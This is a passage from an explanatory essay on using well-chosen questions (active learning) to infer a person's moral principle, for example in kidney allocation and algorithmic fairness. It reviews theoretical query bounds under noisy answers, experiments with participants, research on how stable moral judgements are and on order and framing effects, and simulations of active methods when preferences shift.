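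How much it helps to ask fewer questions depends on what the answer is for. If two principles differ on 1% of ordinary cases, a hospital that picks the wrong one will mispredict the person's verdict for one pair of patients in a hundred. Random questions may be good enough for the hospital, because they quickly eliminate principles that often disagree with the person. But a philosopher who wants to know which principle is right can't ignore the 1% of cases where the two differ.

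The more precisely one wants to know *w*, the greater the advantage of well-chosen questions over random ones. Suppose that every random question tests a value of *w* between 0 and 10, with all values equally likely. After *n* random questions, the remaining range is on average 2/(*n* + 2) of the original, so it would take 2,046 random questions to match ten well-chosen ones. In practice it would take even more, because about half of random pairs don't test *w* at all.

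For principles that weigh *d* features, the standard estimate is that it takes answers to roughly *d*/*e* random questions to find a rule that is wrong about at most a share *e* of ordinary cases. According to Dasgupta, chosen questions can reduce this to about *d* times the logarithm of *d*/*e* in the best case. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures below show how the two numbers grow, not how many questions a real study would need.

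| Ten features, share of cases wrong | Random questions | Chosen questions, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 66 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 133 |

A saving on this scale requires the person to judge by a weighted sum, without error. There must be no threshold like the one in Dasgupta's example, so that two identical patients always tie. The available cases must also include the right comparisons. Freund and colleagues proved that query by committee achieves this kind of saving when the cases and the possible weights are both spread evenly in all directions. Real patients aren't spread like that, since attributes such as age and expected gain tend to be correlated.

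### When people slip

A flip rate above zero raises the minimum because each answer carries less information. At a flip rate of 14%, roughly what experiments with repeated moral cases suggest, an answer is uncertain by 0.58 bits even when the person's principle is known, so even a perfectly chosen question gives at most 0.42 bits of information about the principle. Identifying one principle out of a thousand takes almost 10 bits, so the minimum is about 24 questions (10 / 0.42).

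| Flip rate | Most bits per answer | Minimum for 4 principles | Minimum for 1,000 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 3 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 4 | 19 |
| 14% | 0.42 | 5 | 24 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 17 | 84 |

A real program will usually need more questions than this, because an answer yields the full 0.42 bits only if the question splits the weight evenly. Once one principle has 90% of the weight, no question can do that, and the best one yields 0.16 bits.

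One way to deal with slips is to ask each question several times and go with the majority. With a thousand values of *w* and a flip rate of 14%, asking each of the ten halving questions nine times, 90 questions in all, would give the right value about 96% of the time. A more efficient method keeps a weight for each value of *w* and always tests the value with half the total weight on either side. Castro and Nowak describe a version of this method with a proven guarantee in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*. For the same thousand values, their formula gives at least a 95% chance of success after 60 questions.

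Both calculations assume that slips are independent. With what Golovin and Krause call persistent noise, the same question always gets the same answer, so asking nine times is no better than asking once. The program would then have to use different cases that test the same value of *w*, which helps only if the mistake doesn't carry over to them.

The calculations also assume that the flip rate is no higher for *close calls*, meaning cases whose options the person ranks almost equally. This assumption matters because halving quickly produces close calls. If someone's *w* is 2, the program will soon present cases that test whether *w* is above 1.9 or 2.1, and in those cases the two patients have nearly equal totals.

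Castro and Nowak work out what happens in this situation. They measure excess error, which is how much more often the learned rule mispredicts answers than the best possible rule would, and ask how quickly it can fall. The result depends on how the probability of each answer changes near the tipping point:

- If it jumps, say from 14% to 86%, the excess error can fall exponentially, as it does without noise. Each tenfold reduction costs about the same number of extra questions.
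- If it moves away from 50% in proportion to the distance from the tipping point, a tenfold reduction takes about 10 times as many chosen questions or 32 times as many random ones.
- If it stays close to 50% for longer, moving away with the cube of the distance, a tenfold reduction takes about 32 times as many chosen questions or 56 times as many random ones.

As the curve gets flatter, both numbers approach 100 and the advantage of choosing disappears. Castro and Nowak consider the proportional case the most likely in practice, because small errors in measuring the features can smooth out a jump. So choosing should still help, but much less than we would expect from the halving argument.

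The analysis also extends to rules with many features whose tipping points can form any smooth surface, not only the flat one that a weighted sum produces. With ten features, a moderately smooth surface and the proportional kind of noise, a tenfold reduction takes about 1,800 times as many chosen questions, or 5,600 times as many random ones. Nobody could answer that many questions. For a person with time for 20 questions, assuming a simple form for the rule saves far more questions than choosing them well, though the assumption might be false.

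*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* gives a more encouraging result. For this type of noise and any family of rules of limited complexity, choosing questions always reduces the number needed in the worst case in the long run, compared with asking random ones, but the long run may be well beyond 20 questions. Castro and Nowak note that many practical methods instead do well with a few answers, then fall behind random questioning as answers accumulate. They take this as a sign that the first few answers often sidetrack these methods.

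The most pessimistic results allow any kind of noise, including the kind that arises because the person's principle is not on the list. *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (Kääriäinen, 2006) showed that a method designed for noiseless answers can be adapted to noisy ones, and still save exponentially many questions, if the probability of a flipped answer stays below a fixed limit under 50%. Without such a limit, the savings can vanish. Kääriäinen doubted that noise with such a limit is any more realistic than no noise at all.

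His argument uses a single case that comes up often. Suppose a person would choose A in this case 55% of the time. Being 95% sure of getting a majority for A takes about 270 independent answers. If the person would choose A 51% of the time, it takes about 6,800. Answers about other cases can't replace these, because those cases may not follow the same pattern. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number, however the questions are chosen.

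For a whole family of rules, the corresponding bound depends on how badly the best rule fits. If that rule mispredicts a share *m* of the person's answers, the number of questions needed to find a rule within *e* of it grows at least as fast as (*m*/*e*)<sup>2</sup>. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* later strengthened Kääriäinen's original version of this bound. Suppose the person pays some attention to dependants, so even the best rule based on gain and waiting time gets 10% of verdicts wrong. Getting within 10 percentage points of that rule is easy, since the ratio is 1. Getting within 1 point raises the bound a hundredfold, and getting within a tenth of a point raises it ten-thousandfold. Chosen questions can quickly find a roughly right principle, but they are slow to separate candidates whose differences are smaller than the errors they all make.

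### Trials with people

Economists have used discriminating cases in fairness experiments for decades. As *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) recounts, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) showed people several ways of dividing resources, each with different fairness properties, and asked which was the most just. The 2025 paper continues this work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It compares how fair people find allocations that meet different standards, such as giving everyone at least a certain share or ensuring that nobody prefers someone else's share to their own.

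Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, came closest to testing the whole loop on moral principles. They asked which mathematical definition of fairness best matches each person's judgements about algorithms that predict crime or skin cancer. On each question, a participant saw the race and gender of ten hypothetical people, what two algorithms had predicted about each person, and what was true. The participant said which algorithm was more discriminatory and explained why. The two algorithms were always equally accurate overall, so that differences in accuracy could not affect the answer.

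There were 9,262 possible questions, and each participant answered at most 20. After a random first question, a program selected the rest using Golovin and colleagues' fast approximation to equivalence class edge cutting. The program started with equal weights on four definitions. For each definition, it treated an answer as less reliable when the two algorithms were about equally unequal by that definition, rather than assuming a fixed flip rate. One hundred people took part for each topic. The table shows the share of participants for whom one definition ended with more than 80% of the weight.

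| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people predicted to be positive (to reoffend or have cancer) | 80% | 73% |
| Error parity | Share of people with a wrong prediction | 0% | 3% |
| False discovery parity | Share of positive predictions that are wrong | 2% | 0% |
| False negative parity | Share of true positives that the algorithm misses | 4% | 0% |
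| No definition above 80% | | 14% | 24% |

The program matched 86% of participants to a definition on one topic and 76% on the other, and the definition was usually demographic parity. This surprised the researchers, who had registered in advance their hypotheses that most people would care about equal rates of false positives and false negatives in predictions of crime, and about equal accuracy in medicine.

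Two questions are enough to identify one of four definitions if every answer is accurate. The researchers' simulations needed about 20 because the simulated participants' answers were very noisy. Identifying one of four definitions takes 2 bits, so 20 answers supply 0.1 bits each, about what a flip rate of 32% would allow. With random questions, the same simulations needed at least 600. This thirtyfold reduction is impressive, but the simulated participants behaved exactly as the program assumed. The experiment with people had no group that answered random questions, so it can't show how large the reduction was for them.

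A match with demographic parity also may not mean that the participant supports it. It is the only one of the four definitions that ignores whether the predictions were correct, so someone who glanced at the predictions and skipped the harder comparison would also match it. To test this, Srivastava and colleagues ran a smaller version that calculated the relevant percentages for the participants. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 people on crime, but only 9 of 20 on skin cancer. They took this as confirmation, though the skin cancer result is less than half, and with so few people the drop from 73% could be partly chance.

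The written explanations help interpret the participants without a match. One of them first objected to false negatives and later to differences in accuracy between groups. This person may have been undecided or have held a principle that combines several definitions. The weights alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested chosen questions against random ones on real people. Participants compared policies for allocating scarce critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. The researchers simulated 25 policies with British data and described each by its outcomes, such as the life-years it would save and the chances of survival in each of six age groups. Any two policies could form a question, which gives 300 possible questions.

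Their program recommends a policy without trying to identify the person's principle. It assumes that people judge a policy by a weighted sum of its outcomes, and it tracks which weights are compatible with the person's answers, allowing for some inconsistency. It scores each policy using the compatible weights that make it look worst to the person, then recommends the policy with the highest score. It chooses the question that will raise this highest score the most, whatever the answer is.

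Each participant answered ten chosen questions and ten random ones, with three unrelated puzzles in between to clear their memory. A coin toss decided which set came first. The program then made one recommendation from each set of answers, and the participant finally chose between the two without knowing which set of answers each came from. This comparison doesn't require knowing the participant's real principle, because the participant judges the recommendations directly.

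Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 people and kept 193 after removing careless and repeat entries. About a fifth were indifferent in the final question, in many cases because both sets of answers had led to the same policy. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 (61%) preferred the policy based on chosen questions and 61 (39%) preferred the one based on random questions, a gap that chance would not easily explain. The paper describes this as 21% more users, which is the difference between the two percentages before rounding.

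This saving is much smaller than the one in Srivastava and colleagues' simulations, although the two aren't directly comparable. Ten random questions may be enough to find a decent policy among 25, which leaves less room for improvement. The comparison may also make the chosen questions look better than they are, since both recommendations used the cautious standard that those questions were meant to improve. Without the assumption that people add up weighted outcomes, finding someone's favourite of 25 policies by comparing pairs would take 24 questions, however one chose them, because each comparison rules out only one policy.

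The whole questionnaire took participants 6.5 minutes on average, so they spent less than 20 seconds on each comparison of two policies with more than a dozen outcomes. Nobody checked whether they would have made the same final choice a week later. Johnston and colleagues don't claim that either recommendation was the participant's favourite among all 25 policies.

### What no number of questions settles

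Some principles imply the same verdict on every case. Theories that converge in the way Parfit hoped are one example. A more ordinary example is the rule "the patient with the larger gain gets the kidney, unless the other patient has waited at least 60 years longer". No real patient has waited that long, so this rule agrees with Gain about every pair of patients a hospital will ever see, and only a case about an impossible patient could separate them.

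The experiment on algorithms suggests that people whose principle isn't on the list can still get a confident match to another one. Srivastava and colleagues removed demographic parity from the list, added two other definitions, and repeated the experiment with 50 new participants per topic. About half of the participants no longer had a match (50% for crime and 52% for skin cancer), which is a useful sign that something was missing. But the program still matched the other half to a definition with more than 80% of the weight. In the original experiment, only 6% of people on one topic and 3% on the other had matched a definition other than demographic parity. Some of the new matches may be due to the two added definitions or to the new format required for participants' explanations, but many of the people matched probably judged by demographic parity.

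A longer list reduces this risk and can add relatively few questions. If questions can split the list evenly, going from a thousand principles to a million raises the minimum from 10 questions to 20, or from 24 to 48 at a flip rate of 14%. It is therefore better to include a principle that seems unlikely than to leave it out to save time. This doesn't apply to principles that differ from Gain only by a rare exception of their own, since each may need its own question. Twenty questions can test only about 20 such exceptions, so someone has to decide which ones to ask about.

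## Do people give the same answer twice?

The number of questions the loop needs depends heavily on the flip rate. Keswani and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to use active learning for moral preferences should first consider how much people's answers are likely to vary. Surveys of moral preferences could measure this directly by giving the same person the same case again, but they almost never do.

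### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and people could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the attributes to make repeats harder to recognise. They designed three of the six pairs to be uncontroversial and three to divide people.

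*Stability* is how often a person gives their most frequent answer when shown the same case repeatedly. Someone who chose patient A in 17 out of 20 presentations has a stability of 85%, and so does someone who chose B 17 times. With two possible answers, stability can't be lower than 50%.

The table shows the results of the second study for the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions. The number pairs are again life-years gained and years waited. The patients could also differ in elderly dependants, weight, and the hours they would be able to work after the transplant.

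| Repeated case | Patient A | Patient B | Answers for A | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | (20, 5) | (5, 3) | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | (20, 5) | (10, 5) | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | (10, 1) | (10, 7) | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | (25, 5) | (20, 7) | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | (10, 5) | (20, 3) | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | (5, 7) | (10, 3) | 71.9% | 87.9% |

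The first study had 19 participants and used other attributes, such as past crimes and alcohol consumption. Stability was again about 99% on the uncontroversial cases. Three cases were meant to divide people, but only one did. Answers to that case split 59% to 41%, and stability was 90%. For each of the other two, about 92% of the answers were the same, and stability was 94% to 95%.

Stability varied widely between people. According to an extended version of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, between 15 and 23 people gave the same answer every time to each controversial case in the second study. Another 8 or 9 had a stability below 70%. (The counts add up to 55 people, not 52.) Someone who answered by tossing a coin all 20 times would have a stability of 59% on average, because the patient they chose more often would count as their usual answer. The people with the lowest scores may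 therefore have had no settled view of the case. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six cases.

The evidence is also limited because only four of the repeated cases really divided people. Of the 82 people who signed up for the second study, 30 answered too few questions to be included, and only 29 finished all ten sessions. If less careful people were more likely to drop out, the true stability is lower than measured. Stability would also look too high if people recognised a case and repeated their earlier answer. All the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might answer differently.

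### What the unstable answers have in common

The data do not support carelessness as an explanation for the flips. In the second study, participants were asked to confirm each choice and changed it less than 2% of the time, so few of the flips can be slips of the mouse that people noticed. Quick answers were also no less stable. In the controversial cases, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer on average: 11.4 seconds versus 10.0 in the first case, 13.7 versus 9.1 in the second, and 12.4 versus 9.1 in the third.

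The patients in the first uncontroversial case differed on all five attributes, just like those in the controversial cases, yet its stability was 99%. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people lose track when patients differ in many ways at once.

The best-supported explanation is that people waver on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each attribute, then added up the weighted attributes for each patient. This is how Score works, except that the weights vary from person to person. In the controversial cases, the larger the gap between a person's totals for the two patients, the more stable that person's answers were. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for some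 participants being more stable than others.

Part of this correlation may come from the method. The researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's choices, apparently including the repeated ones. Someone who kept switching on a case would then tend to get weights that make the case look close. The study also did not vary closeness while holding everything else constant, and the researchers say they have no causal evidence. Still, the longer response times support the same conclusion and do not depend on the estimated weights.

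Some of the unstable answers may not be mistakes. A person who finds two patients equally deserving can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing their principle. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this person's way of judging is still stable.

### Whether the principle itself changes

To find out whether people's overall way of judging changes, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session. Each model then predicted a choice for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million pairs in the second study). Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction 81% of the time in the first study and 80% in the second, compared with 75% and 73% for models of different people.

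People are more consistent than they seem from these numbers, in which they agree with themselves only slightly more than they agree with strangers. Sixty answers are too few to determine a model precisely, so models from different sessions would disagree somewhat even if the person's rule never changed. To estimate how much, the researchers created artificial participants who applied a fixed order of priorities without error, starting with waiting time in the second study. The session models for these participants agreed only 88% to 89% of the time, so about half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could be due to the small number of answers.

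The researchers also fitted the models of different people to more data, using all of each person's sessions, which could mean ten times as many answers. With only one session per person, these models would probably have agreed less than 73% of the time, and the difference between self-agreement and agreement with others would have been larger.

Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap, from 89% to 80%, as evidence that people change their decision-making model between sessions. That may be true, but someone who follows a fixed rule and makes mistakes on close calls would also produce a gap, since the artificial participants never made mistakes. One could tell the two explanations apart by comparing each person's real sessions with artificial sessions that follow a fixed rule and include mistakes at that person's rate.

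### Moral dilemmas a week apart

Other moral judgments are like kidney choices in this respect. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, then repeated them 6 to 8 days later with the characters' names changed. In each dilemma, a character can save a group of people by causing the death of one. Participants rated whether the character should do it from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not), with 4 as neutral.

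About half of the ratings changed, which is unsurprising on a seven-point scale. More importantly, 14% of them crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These ratings moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of the changes were more than small shifts around the middle. Crossings were least common (8%) when a surgeon could kill a healthy patient to give the organs to five others, and most common (20%) when someone could flip a switch to divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Almost half of the participants (46%) never crossed the midpoint, 33% did so on one dilemma, and 21% on two or more.

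The 14% in this study is the probability that a person's two answers differ, not a flip rate, since either answer could be the slip. If each answer independently has a probability *f* of being a slip, the two differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), so 14% corresponds to an *f* of about 8%. In the controversial kidney cases, the averages and the spread between people imply that two answers from the same person would differ 18% to 21% of the time. Those cases were less stable than most of the sacrificial dilemmas and about as stable as the one about the gas.

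People might have changed their answers for good reasons, after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited participants back for a third round and analysed 241 people's answers. A reasoned change should usually last, but people who had crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds were more likely than others to cross it again between the second and third. Only 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and they accounted for 19% of the crossings. Measures of open-minded and reflective thinking predicted changes weakly or not at all. People can be wrong about why they changed their minds, so these results don't rule out reasoned changes, but they suggest that such changes were a minority.

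Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, asked 122 adults the same five yes-or-no questions about sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least 8 days apart. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66, which the researchers described as highly consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong later found a correlation of 0.66 too, but worried about its implications for moral philosophy.

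Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each dilemma and averaged the results, whereas Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five dilemmas. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average, so it should be more stable than a single answer. Helzer and colleagues' averages were no more stable than Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's single ratings, which suggests that the yes-or-no answers behind those averages were individually less stable than the ratings.

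In two further studies with 130 and 327 people, Helzer and colleagues collected 32 judgements from each person across eight contexts known to affect how willing people are to sacrifice one person for several. People who were more utilitarian than others in one context tended to be so in the rest, and when the researchers combined many judgements, consistency was nearly perfect. This is good evidence that people differ in lasting ways. But it shows how people compare with each other across many answers, and the loop may drop a principle because of a single answer. Someone who consistently puts more weight on life-years than other people do can still waver between the two patients in Case 2.

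Asking people directly which general principles they accept would not avoid the problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies that asked people twice whether they agreed with general moral statements, and the correlations between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that responses to such statements were about as stable as responses to sacrificial dilemmas on three measures.

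### The order of the questions

A person's answer can also depend on which case came before. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this on professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. One pair of cases came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can save them by pushing a man into its path; in the other, by flipping a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person.

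Of the philosophers who read about pushing first, 73% rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 54% of those who read about the switch first. The order effects were about as large for philosophers as for the other two groups, and also appeared in cases about moral luck and the difference between acting and failing to act.

The order of the cases also affected which principle the philosophers endorsed. Later in the questionnaire, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine gives a reason to treat pushing as worse than using the switch. Among philosophers who had read about the switch first, 62% accepted it, compared with 46% of those who had read about pushing first.

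Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, then looked for conditions that would make these effects smaller. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This roughly doubled the time they took but did not reduce the order effects. Across the whole sample, 24% rated pushing and the switch equally when the switch came first, and 45% when it came second. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the figures were 26% and 56%, though these include people who saw a version with a trapdoor instead of a push.

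The effect of case order on acceptance of the doctrine of double effect did not recur. This time, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second, a difference easily explained by chance. So the evidence that order changes people's verdicts is much stronger than the evidence that it changes the principles they later endorse.

There may also be a pattern in which verdicts change. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects only actions people normally find acceptable, and only when the previous case involved an action they found unacceptable. In the 2015 study, reversing the order moved the average rating of the switch by one point on a seven-point scale, pushing by 0.3 points and the trapdoor by 0.5. The larger shift for the switch fits the pattern, but the other two shifts were also statistically significant,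 so the effect isn't limited to actions people normally find acceptable. Kidney choices may be less vulnerable to it, since people don't normally condemn giving a kidney to either patient.

Wording can have an even larger effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked people to choose between a programme that would save a fixed number of disaster victims and one that might save everyone or no one. When the description gave the number who "will die", 79% of philosophers took the gamble. When it gave the number who "will be saved", 32% did, although the outcomes were the same. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 participants, which found that people's judgement of which of two actions is more moral can also depend on how the researcher asks for it. Someone could therefore consistently pick one patient when asked which of two should get the kidney,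 yet favour the other when asked to rate each one separately.

These experiments mostly compare groups, so they do not show how many individuals would change their answers. A rise from 24% to 45% implies that at least 21 people in 100 would have treated the pair differently in the other order. The real number could be higher because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) that comparisons between groups can't accurately measure the extent of such effects, so they tested four kinds of framing on the same people.

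### What people say about their own answers

Surveys record that an answer changed, but not what the person was thinking. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. They asked which attributes should count, then presented pairs of patients and asked for a decision and the reasons for it.

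Six of the 20 said they were uncertain about some of their judgements or lacked confidence in them. Some of the six noted that they might decide differently if they knew more about the patients, whom the cases describe with only a few numbers. If they guess differently about the missing details each time, their answers could change even though the description hasn't.

During the interview, four people changed an opinion they had already expressed. Keswani and colleagues interpret this as learning, since people were working out what they thought as they went through the cases. This seems to conflict with the survey, in which few changes were due to reasons, but the situations were different. An interviewer who keeps asking why gives people a chance to notice that two of their judgements conflict, whereas survey participants can click through the dilemmas and forget them.

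People also simplified the task in different ways. Some ignored all but a few attributes, and some gave each patient points for the attributes in their favour. Half of the participants used a threshold or valued some units of an attribute more than others, much as Exception gives no weight to a difference in waiting time below 5 years. The methods varied most when a case seemed difficult. If one person can also switch between methods, they could add up points one day, look only at life-years the next, and give a different answer to Case 2 each time, for a reason they accept. In a survey, this would look the same as a slip.

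If people could tell which of their judgements were unstable, a researcher could ask them. Wright (2010), in *On intuitional stability*, reports two studies suggesting that people's intuitions about particular cases are often stable and that people have some awareness of this. She offers this as a reply to sceptics who say we cannot anticipate which intuitions will shift. In the 2015 experiment, however, 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect before taking part, and their order effects were no smaller than those of their colleagues. The two findings are compatible if people can judge how clear a particular case seems to them but are poor judges of whether their opinion on a whole topic is settled.

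### Three kinds of disagreement

"Controversial" or "hard" can describe a case for three reasons, and they have different implications for stability:

- *The principles disagree.* The candidates on the list imply different verdicts. This depends only on the list and the case, so a program can check it before anyone answers.
- *People disagree with each other.* Some choose A and others choose B. This depends on who takes part.
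- *One person finds it a close call.* This depends on that person's way of judging, whatever anyone else thinks.

Only the last of these directly predicts that a person will give different answers on different days. People can disagree with each other even if each person always gives the same answer. If half of a group firmly holds Gain and the other half firmly holds Wait, the group will split evenly on Case 2 and everyone's stability will be 100%. If everyone is unable to decide, the group will also split evenly, but average stability will be close to 59% over 20 presentations. The second controversial kidney case had a split of 53% to 47% and a stability of 86%, which is closer to the first situation. For that case, two answers from different people would differ half the time, and two answers from the same person would differ about a fifth of the time.

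Principles can also disagree about a case that is easy for everyone. Cases 2 and 3, for example, both split the four kidney principles evenly. The table shows how clearly each principle decides these two cases and another case, on which each principle gives the same verdict as on Case 3.

| Case | Gain | Wait | Exception | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2: (15, 2) against (10, 6) | A, by 5 life-years | B, by 4 years | A, 1 year short of the threshold | B, 22 to 19 |
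| Case 3: (25, 1) against (5, 7) | A, by 20 life-years | B, by 6 years | B, 1 year past the threshold | A, 27 to 19 |
| (25, 0) against (1, 8) | A, by 24 life-years | B, by 8 years | B, 3 years past the threshold | A, 25 to 17 |

For someone who holds Score, Case 2 is a much closer call than Case 3, with a margin of 3 points instead of 8. Both cases are a year from the threshold under Exception, so Case 3 may be no easier for someone who holds that principle. The new case is further from that threshold, is at least as clear as Case 3 under the other three principles, and still splits the list evenly.

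A case can be close even when all the principles agree. Every principle on the list favours patient (15, 5) over patient (14, 4). But the margin under Score is 25 to 22, the same as in Case 2, and a person who weighs the two patients' claims might well hesitate. The closeness of the totals matters less to someone who really judges by Gain alone, since 15 is greater than 14 just as clearly as 25 is greater than 5. The size of a margin therefore predicts whether a person will change their answer only if their way of judging responds to it.

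The three kinds of disagreement still tend to occur together. If one patient is ahead on every consideration, sensible principles give the same verdict, most people agree, and few hesitate unless the differences are tiny. When considerations conflict, principles can rank them differently, people can settle the conflict differently, and one person can find them nearly balanced. A program that selects cases where principles give different verdicts will therefore avoid many of the easiest cases, even though it doesn't select for close calls.

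No study seems to have measured stability on cases selected because moral principles disagree about them. Boerstler and colleagues selected cases to divide people, but one can apply the four kidney principles to those cases afterwards. In the second study, all three controversial cases involve a trade-off between life-years gained and waiting time, and none of the three uncontroversial cases do. In the first two controversial cases, Wait favours one patient and the other three principles favour the other. In the third, two principles favour each patient. The trade-off is the same as in Case 2, with one patient gaining 5 more life-years and the other having waited 4 years longer. The patient with the longer wait received 72% of the answers, and average stability was 88%.

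That figure is the nearest estimate we have for a case like Case 2, but the patients in the experiment differed in other ways too. The one who would gain more had two elderly dependants and could work longer hours, but was obese. A direct test would keep those attributes equal and repeat both Case 2 and the choice between (25, 0) and (1, 8) over several weeks. If people change their answers because the options are close, those who hold Score or Exception should do so more often on Case 2 than on the other choice, even though the principles divide evenly on both.

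## What unstable answers do to the procedure

Unstable answers slow down any method of learning a principle. They can cause more problems when a program chooses the questions, because the program uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next. Keswani and colleagues studied this by simulating people whose answers vary in known ways.

### The simulations

Each simulated person compared pairs of options with 3 to 15 features, each valued from 1 to 10. The person gave each feature a random weight between −1 and 1, added up the weighted features as in Score, and chose the option with the higher total. Each condition had 50 simulated people, who answered between 5 and 50 questions. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers, then checked how often it predicted that person's choices in 1,000 other comparisons.

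They compared random questions with two active methods, each of which searched 1,000 new random comparisons before every question. The first, which they call version-space-based, picked the comparison closest to a tie under the rule fitted so far. The second, a Bayesian method, used BALD to pick the comparison with the highest expected information gain. All three methods fitted the same kind of rule to the answers, so only the questions differed.

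Both active methods beat random questions in every setting when preferences were stable, answers had no noise, and people judged by a weighted sum. The researchers then violated these assumptions one at a time.

### A change of mind halfway through

In the first set of conditions, the weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some simulated people simplified their rule to a single feature, some went from using one feature to using all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights.

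With 5 features, the Bayesian method usually recovered after people changed how they weighed the features. When people simplified to their most important feature after 10 questions, it overtook random questioning within another 10, and it did so within 20 after a switch to entirely new weights. With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the run, and sometimes did worse. Smaller changes did less harm, and both methods recovered well and stayed ahead of random questioning when people only narrowed their attention to their four most important features.

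A late change in the person's rule hurts every method, because the fitted rule has to account for the old answers as well as the new ones. If the change comes after 30 questions, 30 of the first 50 answers reflect a rule the person no longer holds. More features also mean more weights to relearn.

Keswani and colleagues attribute the extra damage to the active methods' dependence on earlier answers. Suppose someone's exchange rate *w* is 2, and a program has halved the range from 0 to 10 five times, leaving 1.88 to 2.19. If *w* now jumps to 6, a program that eliminates values can only move its estimate up towards 2.19. One that keeps weights can recover, but slowly, because well-chosen questions have given it stronger evidence for the old value than random questions would have. Three of the five answers count against 6, so at a flip rate of 10% the odds favour 2 over 6 by 9<sup>3</sup>, or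 729 to 1. Five random questions would include only two, on average, that separate 2 from 6, which makes the odds about 81 to 1.

### A rule outside the model

The second set of conditions gave people rules that no weighted sum can reproduce exactly. Some used a short decision tree, with thresholds like the one in Exception. After 30 questions, the Bayesian method was slightly better than random questions when there were many features. With few features, both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse.

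Other simulated people gave one feature more or less weight depending on another, as someone might who cares more about a patient's dependants when the patient is young. The active methods kept their advantage only when there were few such interactions. In the last condition, the simulated people used features that the program couldn't see. As more features were missing, all the methods became less accurate, and the advantage of choosing questions shrank.

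The likely reason is that the score measures disagreement among the rules in the model, which may disagree about the wrong things. Suppose someone holds Exception, but the program considers only rules of the form "gain plus *w* times the wait". No value of *w* fits that person's answers to Cases 1 and 2, since one requires more than 1.67 and the other less than 1.25. The program will keep testing values in that region, and the answers will keep contradicting each other, because they depend on whether the difference in waiting time reaches 5 years, which no value of *w* can express. Random questions at least give the program the ordinary mix of cases, so it tends to settle on the weighted sum that best predicts those.

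### Two kinds of noise

The last set of conditions made the simulated people's answers noisy in two ways. In the first, the simulated person added up the features correctly, but a random error then disturbed the comparison, which mostly affects close calls. The Bayesian method, BALD, beat random questions even when this noise was strong, and at one fairly high noise setting it was ahead after as few as 20 questions. The method that looks for near-ties beat random questions only when the noise was weak. That makes sense, because it selects the comparisons that this noise affects most, whereas BALD gives them a lower score.

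In the other version, the person drew new weights at random around their usual ones before each question. The active methods did about as well as asking random questions at almost every noise level, and kept an advantage only when the noise was small.

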